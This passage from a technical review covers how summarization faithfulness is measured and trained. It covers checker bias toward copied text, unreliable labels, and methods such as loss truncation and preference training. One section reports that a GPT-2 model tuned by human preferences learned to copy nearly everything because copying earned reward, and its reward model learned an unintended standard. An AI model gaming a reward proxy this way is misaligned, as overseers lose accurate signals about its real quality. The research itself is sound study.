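The strict rule makes summaries easier to check, because a reader who has the article can confirm any supported statement but needs another source to check an addition. In the BART summaries, a reader who trusted every unsupported name and number would have been wrong about half of the time. Automatic methods reduce that risk but do not remove it. A model may also add outdated information, such as the name of someone who has left office. These drawbacks matter more in a summary of a contract or a medical record than in a short news item, where the writer of the reference would probably have included the title too. A true addition is unfaithful under the usual definition,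 but whether it is a fault depends on the purpose of the summary.

### Do automatic checkers detect errors or missing overlap?

Human judgments are expensive, so researchers often use programs to score how well a source supports a summary. If these programs only measure shared wording, they will give high scores to misleading copies and low scores to accurate paraphrases.

In *FEQA*, Durmus and colleagues compared several such scores with their human ratings of faithfulness. The table shows the correlations for 748 sentences from CNN/DailyMail models and 286 from XSum models. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean no relationship.

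| Score | What it measures | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Shared single words | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| ROUGE-2 | Shared word pairs | 0.13 | −0.06 |
| BLEU-4 | Shared sequences of up to four words | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| BERTScore | Similarity of the words in meaning | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Relation extraction | Shared facts of the form "who did what" | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Entailment model | Whether one text follows from the other | 0.03 | −0.06 |
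| FEQA | Matching answers to questions | 0.32 | 0.26 |

The overlap scores correlated weakly with the ratings on CNN/DailyMail and not significantly on XSum, where nearly all the wording is new. BERTScore's correlation also became insignificant on XSum, but it barely changed in size, and 286 sentences are too few to distinguish a correlation of 0.10 from zero. The entailment model did poorly on both collections. Durmus and colleagues suggest that such models learn to treat overlapping words as a sign of support, which makes it hard for them to distinguish true sentences from false ones when both resemble the source.

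Their own method, FEQA, tests content by asking questions. It hides a name or noun phrase in the summary sentence, and a version of BART writes a question that the hidden phrase answers. For example, hiding "1958" in "Sally was born in 1958" would produce "When was Sally born?". A question-answering model then looks for the answer in the article. If the two answers differ, the summary probably contains an error. For the sentence about the footballers, the question was who, along with Steven Reid, could return for the match. The answer was "Dean Marney" in the summary and "Ross Wallace" in the article.

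FEQA had the highest correlation on both collections and was the only score with a significant correlation on XSum, though at 0.26 it was still low. The question-answering model behaved correctly in 78 of the 100 question-and-answer pairs that the researchers inspected. FEQA also relies on word matching in its last step, where it compares the two answers by the words they share. It therefore gives a lower score when one answer is "Donald Trump" and the other includes the title of president.

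### Checkers that follow copying

Later checkers agreed better with human ratings, but part of that agreement came from rewarding copied text. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation*, Durmus, Ladhak and Hashimoto (2022) examined two of these checkers, FactCC and DAE, on 16 systems' summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. FactCC is a BERT model trained on sentences taken from articles and altered versions of those sentences. DAE, Goyal and Durrett's detector, checks the grammatical links in a sentence.

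The researchers compared both checkers, FactCC and DAE, with density, which measures how long the copied fragments are. Density agreed with the human ratings about as well as DAE did, and better than FactCC did. Both checkers also correlated more strongly with density than with the ratings (0.59 against 0.36 for FactCC, and 0.76 against 0.38 for DAE).

A good checker's scores should correlate somewhat with density, since copied text in this collection is more often faithful. The more informative test looked at systems that reword a lot and are still accurate. For each pair of systems, the researchers tested whether a score correctly identified the one that people had rated as more faithful. Guessing would be right half the time.

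| Score | All pairs of systems | Pairs of accurate systems that reword |
|---|---|---|
| Density | 81% | 40% |
| FactCC | 79% | 38% |
| DAE | 80% | 38% |
| Checker trained to ignore density | 85% | 59% |

On all pairs, the trained checkers did no better than density. Among the accurate systems that reword, both were worse than guessing. The human ratings in that group were all above 4.5 out of 5, so some of the differences between systems may be noise. But these are the systems a developer most needs to compare.

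The checker in the last row has an extra component that predicts density from the checker's internal representation of the text. Training adjusts the representation so that this prediction fails, which forces the checker to rely on something else. This checker did better on both tests, though 59% is only slightly better than chance.

Purely extractive summaries show the other side of the bias, in which scores miss errors in copied text, because these errors lie outside the wording of any one sentence. Zhang, Wan and Bansal compared five existing scores with the number of error types that annotators found. The correlations were −0.04 for ROUGE-2, 0.05 for DAE, 0.11 for FactCC, 0.17 for a question-based method and 0.37 for BERTScore. DAE reported almost no errors for any of the 16 systems. FactCC was trained on unaltered article sentences as examples of faithful text, so it tends to approve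 any copied sentence.

Their replacement, ExtEval, looks for the faults in the typology. It checks whether a pronoun refers to the same thing in the summary as in the article, whether the first mention of someone is a pronoun, whether a word such as "but" appears without the sentence it depends on, and whether the summary's tone differs from the article's. Its correlation was 0.54. However, the researchers chose its word lists from the same summaries, and the correlation was only 0.10 to 0.16 on the output of four extractive systems from another collection. Of the 32 references that ExtEval flagged as incorrect, 28 were actual errors, fewer than half of those the annotators had found.

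### The effect of rewriting a summary

If a checker measures support, its score should stay the same when someone rewrites a summary without changing its meaning. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) tested six checkers this way in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, using summaries of science fiction stories, court judgments and computer science papers. GPT-4o wrote seven variants of each summary, for example by paraphrasing it, replacing words with synonyms or turning statements into equivalent negations.

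All six checkers' scores changed to some degree. AlignScore, which was used to compare decoding methods for BART and Llama, gave much lower scores to paraphrased, negated and shortened summaries of court judgments, but was more stable on the stories and papers. Scores from MiniCheck, a seven-billion-parameter LLM fine-tuned for checking, changed very little except on negations. The researchers used an automatic entailment check, rather than human judgments, to confirm that the variants kept their meaning. That check may share some of the weaknesses under test.

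### Low scores for exact copies

A checker can also make the opposite mistake and reject text copied from the source. *SINBRIEF* (Lasandi and Jayatilleke, 2026) describes a summarizer for Sri Lankan laws written in Sinhala. The summarizer groups a law's sentences, links their words in a network and builds new sentences by random walks through it. A trained model then selects the best ones. The researchers, native Sinhala speakers, found grammatical errors in the results.

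They scored the summaries with SummaC, which uses an entailment model to estimate whether sentences in the source support each sentence of the summary.

| Method | Density | SummaC score |
|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the law | 8.2 | 0.488 |
| PacSum (selects sentences) | 8.2 | 0.481 |
| TextRank (selects sentences) | 7.6 | 0.648 |
| SinBrief with Llama 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.752 |

A law plainly supports its own first three sentences, yet SummaC scored them far below sentences assembled by a random walk. Lasandi and Jayatilleke attribute this to the length and complexity of legal sentences, which differ greatly from the news text on which SummaC's developers tested it. Its entailment model verifies shorter sentences more easily. The laws' language may be another cause, since the developers built SummaC for English. Lasandi and Jayatilleke treat the scores only as relative indicators,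 but even a relative ranking has little value if it puts ungrammatical recombinations above exact copies. Automatic checkers therefore do not always favour copying, and on unfamiliar kinds of text their scores may measure neither support nor overlap.

### LLMs as judges

Many researchers now ask an LLM whether a source supports a summary. The evidence on whether LLMs also favour copied text is indirect, because the recent studies do not compare the LLMs' verdicts with the overlap between summary and source.

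Some results suggest that LLMs depend less on shared wording. In tests by Koupaee and colleagues, Llama 3 judged whether summaries were faithful with a balanced accuracy of 60% on CNN/DailyMail and 68% on XSum, where 50% is chance. The overlap scores of 2020, by contrast, had done worse on XSum. But the errors on XSum are often invented facts, which are easier to notice than the misplaced connections typical of CNN/DailyMail, so Llama 3's higher accuracy on XSum may come from the type of error rather than from less dependence on shared wording.

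Liu and colleagues used the five models in their study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, as judges, and excluded each model's ratings of its own summaries. All five rated the human summaries higher than the models' for faithfulness and informativeness. The human summaries had a more varied vocabulary and followed the order of the source less closely, so the judges did not simply prefer the text closest to the source.

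LLMs do not prefer extracts when they judge overall quality. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), four small LLMs compared an LLM's summaries with those of four older extractive methods. Three chose the LLM's summary every time, and the fourth did so in at least 97% of cases. Extracts often read badly, so this doesn't test how the judges assess whether the source supports a summary.

LLM judges have other biases. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports that they handle paraphrase better than overlap scores do, but that the fewer words an LLM summary shares with a human one, the more they prefer the LLM summary. *Real-World Summarization* (2025) reports that, in summaries of hotel descriptions, some LLMs systematically mark too many errors and others too few.

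Fluent writing also misleads LLMs that check summaries for errors. Koupaee and colleagues observed that an LLM could often explain an error correctly once it was told that the summary was unfaithful, although it had missed the error before. They therefore had a group of LLM agents debate whether a summary was faithful, assigning half of them to each side. Balanced accuracy rose to 67% on CNN/DailyMail and 75% on XSum. The agents missed fewer errors but raised more false alarms.

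### Unreliable human labels

All these comparisons treat human labels as correct, an assumption that Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) question in *Averaging Bias*. Under the usual strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes a whole summary unfaithful, but people may accept a summary that is mostly right. To test this, they had five open-weight LLMs judge every sentence in four collections of labelled summaries. In two collections, the human labels matched the average of the sentence judgments more closely than the strict rule for all five LLMs. In the other two, this was true for three of the five.

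The researchers also looked at summaries that people had labelled faithful but in which all five LLMs had flagged a sentence. These made up between 2% and 40% of the summaries labelled faithful, depending on the collection. An annotator reviewed 78 of the flagged sentences and confirmed that 61 were unfaithful. A strict checker can therefore correlate poorly with human labels because it finds real errors that people missed. The LLMs also made mistakes, and even the best one was wrong on 10% to 14% of sentences when judged against an annotator's labels.

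### Ambiguous cases

Some summaries have no single correct label. Koupaee and colleagues call a summary ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable interpretation and the source supports only some of them. In their main example, a summary reports that Angela Merkel made a remark after "Donald Trump's comments on climate change and Brexit". The summary is faithful if it means that Trump commented only on climate change and that Brexit was a separate event, but not if it means that he commented on both.

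Linguists applied this definition to 770 summary sentences about meetings and found 131 of them (17%) ambiguous. Much of the ambiguity came from rewording. The researchers illustrate their categories with news summaries. One summary changes "converted trawler" to "fishing boat". A trawler is a fishing boat, but a converted one may no longer be. Another says that parents who rescued a boy from a pit "jumped in", which is likely but not stated in the source.

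Other studies handle unclear cases differently. Zhang, Wan and Bansal count a pronoun without a clear referent as an error, although they accept that such a summary is consistent with its source. Annotators for *Averaging Bias* could label a sentence faithful, unfaithful or unclear. FaithBench has a category for disputed passages. Many older collections offer only two labels, so annotators have to choose one interpretation.

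This choice affects how well checkers score. When Koupaee and colleagues removed the ambiguous sentences, every method they tested agreed better with the human labels. The best automatic method for finding such sentences, which used the arguments from the debates, reached a balanced accuracy of only 71%.

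## How does training teach models to copy and to add unsupported content?

Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next word of a reference summary, so the model can pick up any habit of the people who wrote the references, including their wording and the details they added from outside the article. Fine-tuned summarizers copy from the first steps of training but take longer to learn to add unsupported details.

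### Copying comes first

In *Training Dynamics for Text Summarization Models*, Goyal, Xu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the large versions of BART and PEGASUS on CNN/DailyMail, XSum and MediaSum, a collection of broadcast interviews with summaries. They saved each model at nine points during training and once at the end. They had every saved version summarize 800 articles, then measured how many of the one- to four-word sequences in each summary occurred in the article.

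All the models copied heavily at first, probably because pretraining had taught them to, and copied less as training continued. On XSum, BART reached the references' level of copying after 10% of its training and PEGASUS after about 30%. On CNN/DailyMail, copying stopped declining after about 30% of training for BART and 60% for PEGASUS, when both models were still copying far more than the journalists. The MediaSum models did not reach their references' level either. The models reached that level only on XSum, even though it required the biggest change in behaviour.

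Goyal and colleagues suspected that the models were overfitting to easy examples. To test this, they took 1,000 training examples and compared the quarter whose references shared the most word pairs with their articles to the quarter whose references shared the fewest. On CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, BART gave much higher probabilities to the references with the most overlap. On XSum, where few references copy much, it gave both groups similar probabilities.

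More training did raise the probability of the reworded references, but a decoder that takes the most probable word keeps copying until the new word becomes more probable than the copied one. For example, if a paraphrase rises from 0.10 to 0.30 (invented figures) while the article's own word stays at 0.60, the summary doesn't change. Even a BART model that had already learned to reword on XSum went back to copying after a few training steps on CNN/DailyMail.

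### Errors come later

Goyal and colleagues expected the models to make most of their errors early in training and then improve. They counted the sentences with errors at each checkpoint, using Goyal and Durrett's automatic detector instead of human judges.

On CNN/DailyMail, the error rate rose and fell with the amount of new wording. When BART's copying dropped suddenly at about 30% of training, its error rate rose. This is weak evidence, because the error detector (DAE) tends to rate copied text as more accurate and might report more errors in reworded summaries even if they were accurate.

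On XSum, the error rate kept rising gradually after the early part of training while the amount of copying stayed about level, so neither additional rewording nor a bias towards copied text explains the increase. Over roughly the same period, BART's single-word ROUGE score, the usual measure of summary quality, rose from 41.9 to 44.7.

The probabilities of individual reference words suggest why. One XSum article reports that army experts examined a suspect package at an office in Belfast. Its reference summary contains "package", which the article supports, and "Party", which it does not. BART gave "package" a high probability early in training, but it learned "Party" much later and gave it a lower probability. A model can use the article to predict a supported word, but it has to learn what BBC journalists tend to add to predict an unsupported one.

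### Leaving words out of training

Goyal and colleagues used this difference in difficulty to change what the models learned. Training measures how badly a model predicted each reference token by its loss:

loss = −ln P(token given article and reference so far)

A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.95 has a loss of 0.05, and one to which it gave 0.05 has a loss of 3.0. Ordinary training adjusts the model to reduce the loss over all tokens. The researchers' method, token-level loss truncation, ignores some of them:

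1. Train in the ordinary way for the first few thousand steps.
2. At each later step, compute the loss of every token in the references.
3. Compare each loss with a threshold, which is a chosen percentile of the losses of the latest 10,000 tokens.
4. Set the losses on one side of the threshold to zero and update the model with the rest.

In CNN/DailyMail, the tokens with a low loss are mostly copied from the article, so ignoring them during training makes the model reword more. In XSum, the tokens with a high loss are often unsupported by the article, and ignoring them makes the model more faithful.

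One XSum reference reports that the Bristol flanker Jack Lam has a new two-year contract with "the Championship club" until 2018. The article calls the player only "Lam" and doesn't mention the Championship or 2018. After 5,000 ordinary steps, the method began to ignore "Jack", "Championship", "until" and "2018", but it kept "Lam". It also ignored "two" and the "flank" in "flanker", but kept "year" and the ending "er", because these are easy to predict from the token before. The model therefore no longer learned how to start these unsupported phrases, but it still learned how to finish some of them. Likewise, only the first unsupported token stood out in the entropy measurements on XSum and on LLM responses.

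The method selects words by difficulty, but the article may still support a difficult word. For example, Lam says that "two more years takes me up to 30", so a reader could reasonably infer the length of the contract.

The method was also used for the opposite purpose. One reference, about the goalkeeper Dida partly winning an appeal, reads "Milan goalkeeper Dida is partially successful against a two-match UEFA ban". The method ignored "goalkeeper" and "Dida" and kept "partially", "successful" and "against", which rephrase the article.

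On CNN/DailyMail and MediaSum, ignoring easy tokens for the last 5,000 of 8,000 training steps made the models copy about as much as the reference summaries do. Goyal and colleagues measured these models' overlap with the article but not their accuracy. The extra rewording may have made them less accurate, since BART's accuracy fell when Dreyer and colleagues used decoding constraints to make it reword more.

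On XSum, ignoring hard tokens for the last 5,000 of 10,000 steps lowered the rate of errors the detector found in summaries, while ROUGE scores and the amount of new wording stayed similar. An earlier method by Kang and Hashimoto, which ignores whole summaries with a high average loss, did no better than ordinary training. Goyal and colleagues suggest that three or four wrong words in a 20-word summary raise its average loss too little for this method to exclude it.

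### Correcting the references

If models learn errors from the unsupported material in XSum's references, they should make fewer errors when trained on references without it. Wan and Bansal (2022) tested this in *FACTPEGASUS* with a program that checks whether the names, dates and numbers in a reference appear in the article. It replaces any missing item with a similar one from the article, or deletes it if there is none. For example, one reference mentions "Mikel Arteta" but the article has only "Arteta", so the program removes the first name.

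Wan and Bansal fine-tuned the same pretrained model on the original and the corrected XSum references:

| Automatic measure | Original references | Corrected references |
|---|---|---|
| Words with an error (DAE) | 12.3% | 6.1% |
| Sentences with an error (DAE) | 59.3% | 39.0% |
| FactCC score (higher is better) | 24.9 | 33.8 |
| ROUGE-L | 33.0 | 31.2 |

Both runs used the same model and articles, so they are better evidence that flawed references cause errors than a comparison between XSum and CNN/DailyMail. Correcting the references halved the share of wrong words, but DAE still found an error in 39% of sentences. Some of these errors may come from flaws that the program can't find, such as an invented event, and others from causes unrelated to the references. ROUGE fell, as expected, because the test references still contain unsupported additions, and a model that leaves them out matches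 fewer words.

The full system, FactPEGASUS, uses two other changes. In PEGASUS-style pretraining, the model learns to write sentences that have been removed from a document. Wan and Bansal chose sentences that FactCC judged consistent with the rest of the document, so that the model would not learn to write about a fire in Denver from a text about one in Seattle. During fine-tuning, they trained the model to distinguish the correct summary from copies with the wrong names. Crowd workers judged the system's XSum summaries factual 40% of the time, compared with 25% for a BART model of the same size, and found the two models' summaries about equally informative.

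Even a little flawed training data can make a model produce more errors. A PEGASUS-style model started to make more errors after fine-tuning on only ten XSum examples, while FactPEGASUS made fewer errors as it trained on more examples.

CNN/DailyMail has flawed references too, though fewer of them. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues found in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) that people preferred the first three sentences of an article to the journalists' highlights. To check this surprising result, they examined 143 of the comparisons, including 20 in which people had strongly preferred the article's opening. In 13 of these 20, the highlights left out a key point, and in 10 they contained information not in the article. The highlights often assume that the reader has seen the headline, which is not part of the dataset.

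### Phrases learned by rote

Even a completely accurate reference can cause errors. BART had already produced memorized phrases, such as the opening of a BBC column, when the article was removed from its input. Choubey, Fabbri and colleagues (2023) show in *Lexical Repetitions Lead to Rote Learning* that such phrases can replace what the article says. They gave three models trained on XSum a report about the US congressional committee investigating the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. All three summaries referred instead to the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election, a subject that appears several times in XSum's training summaries.

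The standard test hides this fault because XSum's articles were divided at random into training and test sets. Many test articles cover the same events as training articles, so a phrase remembered from training will often be correct. Choubey and colleagues sorted the test articles by how many of the four-word sequences in their references also occur in training references. ROUGE scores for word pairs were up to five times higher for the most familiar references than for the most novel ones. On CNN/DailyMail, they were at most about 1.5 times higher.

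They also counted remembered names, which appear in the generated summary and the reference but not in the article. These became more common as the references became more familiar. The effect was strongest in a model that looks up a similar training summary and adds it to its input. That model's share of remembered names more than tripled from the most novel group to the most familiar one.

To test whether repetition was the cause, Choubey and colleagues selected training sets in which no four-word sequence occurred more often than a set limit. They trained BART on three random selections for each limit. On XSum, a higher limit led to more remembered names and fewer names the article supports. They also changed a name in an article and had the models summarize the new version. Models whose training data had more repetition were more likely to ignore the change and write the original name.

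A strict limit excludes many training examples. On the most novel test summaries, the models trained under the strictest limit still reached up to 95% of the ROUGE score of the models trained on all the data, but they fell further behind on familiar ones. Choubey and colleagues therefore propose training first on all the data, then training the model on a varied subset to rank its own candidate summaries.

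### Do better training methods only teach more copying?

A method that makes a model more faithful may do so by making it copy more. To check for this, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, propose measuring how faithful a model becomes from copying alone, then testing whether a new method does better at the same level of copying.

Ladhak and colleagues sorted the training data into four groups by coverage, the share of a reference summary's words that appear in fragments copied from the source. They then fine-tuned a separate BART model on each group, without any technique for improving faithfulness. They plotted the four models' faithfulness against their coverage, and the line through the four points is the trade-off curve. A method improves what they call effective faithfulness only if its point lies above this line.

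One of the datasets was Gigaword, in which a model writes a headline from the first sentence of a news article. Three crowd workers judged each of 200 headlines per model. The last column of the table gives a straight-line estimate between the two nearest points on the curve.

| Gigaword | Coverage | Faithful | Curve at the same coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% | – |
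| Trained on the second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% | – |
| Trained on the third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% | – |
| Trained on the most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% | – |
| Trained on all the data | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss truncation, whole summaries | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| Training only on words that DAE accepts | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss truncation (Kang and Hashimoto's version) and the DAE-based method both score three or four points higher than the model trained on all the data, but they also copy more, and neither rises above the curve. With 200 headlines per system, they are too close to the curve to say that they fall below it. The DAE method did rise above the curve on WikiHow, a collection of how-to articles, so its effect was inconsistent.

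The curve is an imperfect control because references with low coverage contain more words from outside the source, and some of those words are probably unsupported. Models trained on these references may therefore be less faithful partly because the references are flawed, not only because the models reword more. If so, a method could rise above the curve by cleaning the data.

The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method. All four models write a headline, a version of FactCC fine-tuned on human judgments scores each one, and the selector picks the headline with the lowest coverage among those classified as faithful. The selected headlines had much lower coverage than those of the model trained on all the data and were about as faithful. When human judgments replaced FactCC in a similar procedure, the selected headlines were 98% faithful with a coverage of 63.6%. So at least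 one of the four models had written a faithful headline for almost every article, and the difficulty was recognizing it.

Wan and Bansal later plotted FactPEGASUS on the same graph, using the same Gigaword articles and rating form. FactPEGASUS lies above the curve, so its gain did not come only from copying. They did not draw the curve for XSum, the dataset on which FactPEGASUS improved most.

### Human preferences and copying

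Training does not have to use reference summaries at all. In Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, people instead chose the best of four summaries that a model had written. The researchers started from GPT-2, an early language model, and used 60,000 such choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which summary people would prefer. They then adjusted GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more likely when they earn a high reward. The full reward for a summary y of a text x was

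R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) ÷ ρ(y|x))

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the probability that the model being trained gives the summary, and ρ is the probability that the original model gives it. The second term penalizes the model for moving too far from the original, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

The model copied nearly everything, although neither its design nor the instructions called for copying. The first two columns show how often each model copied whole sentences. The researchers also checked 30 summaries from each collection for accuracy.

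| Training after pretraining | Copied, Reddit posts | Copied, CNN/DailyMail | Accurate, Reddit posts | Accurate, CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human preferences | 71% | 98% | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Reference summaries, then preferences | 6% | 30% | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

The model trained only on references was accurate in 8 and 19 cases out of 30. When the models paraphrased, they often swapped names or joined sentences wrongly.

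Ziegler and colleagues offer two explanations for the copying. The first is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. The instructions asked labelers to mark summaries down for false or repeated content, but did not mention copied text. GPT-2 already copied some of the time before the new training. Those summaries were accurate, so they earned a higher reward and became more common.

The second explanation is that some labelers looked for copied text as a quick way to check accuracy. The labelers preferred the copying model's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 84% on CNN/DailyMail. Part of that preference may be justified, since CNN/DailyMail's highlights have faults. But the labelers chose the same Reddit summary as the researchers only 46% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. This suggests that the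 reward model learned a standard the researchers did not intend.

Stiennon and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the earlier study, then changed the procedure by collecting the judgments in large batches, training the labelers and giving them regular feedback. Labelers now agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons between two summaries. The new models were also larger, with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters, and learned from reference summaries of Reddit posts before learning from preferences.

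The researchers measured copying by finding the longest series of word pairs that appears in the same order in the summary and the source, then dividing its length by the number of pairs in the summary. This is stricter than counting shared pairs in any order, so the figures are not comparable with the earlier ones for BART or the pointer-generator.

| Overlap in word pairs | Reddit, 1.3 billion | Reddit, 6.7 billion | CNN/DailyMail, 1.3 billion | CNN/DailyMail, 6.7 billion |
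|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 67% | 61% | 76% | 76% |
| Reddit references | 49% | 49% | 60% | 57% |
| Reddit references, then preferences | 53% | 46% | 65% | 51% |

Preference training made the smaller model copy slightly more and the larger one slightly less. Labelers rated the larger model's summaries of Reddit posts as more accurate than those of the same model trained only on reference summaries. Preference training can therefore improve accuracy without increasing copying.

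It is unclear which of the changes prevented the copying. In the study by Ziegler and colleagues, the model that first learned from reference summaries also copied little, so the starting point may matter as much as the labelers' training. That model was often wrong, though, and Stiennon and colleagues' larger models and better judgments may both have helped with accuracy. The labelers still slightly preferred copied text. Between two summaries by the same 1.3-billion-parameter model, they chose the one with more copying 58% of the time.

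### Training an LLM to prefer copied answers

Long and colleagues found that LLMs that copy more make fewer errors in RAGTruth's question answering. They then trained models to copy, calling the result CopyPasteLLM. For each of 365 questions with a supporting text, an LLM wrote three ordinary answers and three that rely on copying. The first copying method reorders relevant sentences from the text, the second adds short linking phrases between them, and the third revises an answer until it copies enough. The researchers used automatic scores for faithfulness, copying, relevance and fluency to discard weak answers, and another LLM ranked the rest.

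This gave about five pairs per question, each with a better and a worse answer. When the correct answer to a question was known, the researchers added it to the best copying candidate and added wrong answers to the other copying candidates. They then trained three small LLMs with direct preference optimization, which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one without a separate reward model.

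The main test of CopyPasteLLM used a part of the FaithEval benchmark in which each passage contradicts well-known facts and the correct answer is the one the passage gives. The version based on Llama 3 answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 80.2% for the best competing method, which was trained on 18,000 examples. But CopyPasteLLM had already been trained on similar questions, since 241 of its 365 training questions came from the same part of FaithEval. The researchers left those 241 out of the test.

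ConFiQA, another benchmark with altered passages, gives a fairer comparison because none of the 365 questions came from it. On its three sets of questions, the Llama 3 version scored between 81% and 87%, while the best rival not trained on ConFiQA scored between 74% and 81%. Accuracy on true passages also rose, from an average of 90.3% to 95.7% across the three LLMs and two benchmarks tested.

Long and colleagues conclude from the models' internal values that CopyPasteLLM relies less on what it learned in pretraining. Their analysis counts a word as coming from the passage if it occurs there, so, like any matching rule, it can count a word recalled from pretraining as copied.

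All of these tests use question answering, usually with a short answer to choose or find. A question identifies which part of the text matters, while a news summary requires the model to choose the content itself and join passages, which is where copied text tends to mislead. Long and colleagues also warn that a model that relies on its source will repeat the source's errors, as it must to score well on FaithEval.

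### Training against marked errors

Some methods train directly on a model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues, who had GPT-4o mark the unsupported passages in more than 100,000 LLM summaries, used the markings to fine-tune the four small LLMs that had written them. The models learned from the faithful summaries in the ordinary way. For the unfaithful ones, the researchers compared three methods:

- **Gradient ascent** reverses the ordinary loss for each marked token, so training lowers the token's probability p by minimizing ln p.
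- **Unlikelihood training** minimizes −ln(1 − p) for each marked token.
- **Task vector negation** fine-tunes one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. It then adds part of the first copy's change in weights to the original model and subtracts part of the second's.

The first two methods, gradient ascent and unlikelihood training, behave differently once a marked token has become unlikely. If p falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, ln p falls from −4.6 to −9.2, so gradient ascent can still lower its loss a lot by making the token even less likely. The unlikelihood loss falls only from 0.01 to 0.0001, so it can barely fall any further. This fits the results the researchers got when they gave the marked errors more weight. Gradient ascent worked only with a weight of about 1% and could otherwise destroy a model's ability to write coherent text, while unlikelihood training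 still helped at 70%.

Compared with fine-tuning only on the faithful summaries, task vector negation raised the AlignScore of the eight-billion-parameter Llama from 0.900 to 0.924 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.906 to 0.935 on XSum. Unlikelihood training worked better on the two smallest models. In a dialogue about a birthday party, Robert offers to collect some balloons and asks Pam to text him the store's address. The ordinary fine-tuned model wrote that Robert provided the address. With unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that he asked for it. With task vector negation, it wrote that Pam gave him the address and wanted help with the shopping, cooking and cleaning, none of which she says.

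The evaluation used only automatic scores. One came from GPT-4o, which had also marked the training data, so a model could score well by avoiding only the errors that GPT-4o detects. AlignScore is a separate model, but it can give lower scores to accurate paraphrases. Huang and colleagues did not measure how much the models copied before and after training, so we can't tell from their results whether the models learned to paraphrase more accurately or to stay closer to the source's wording.
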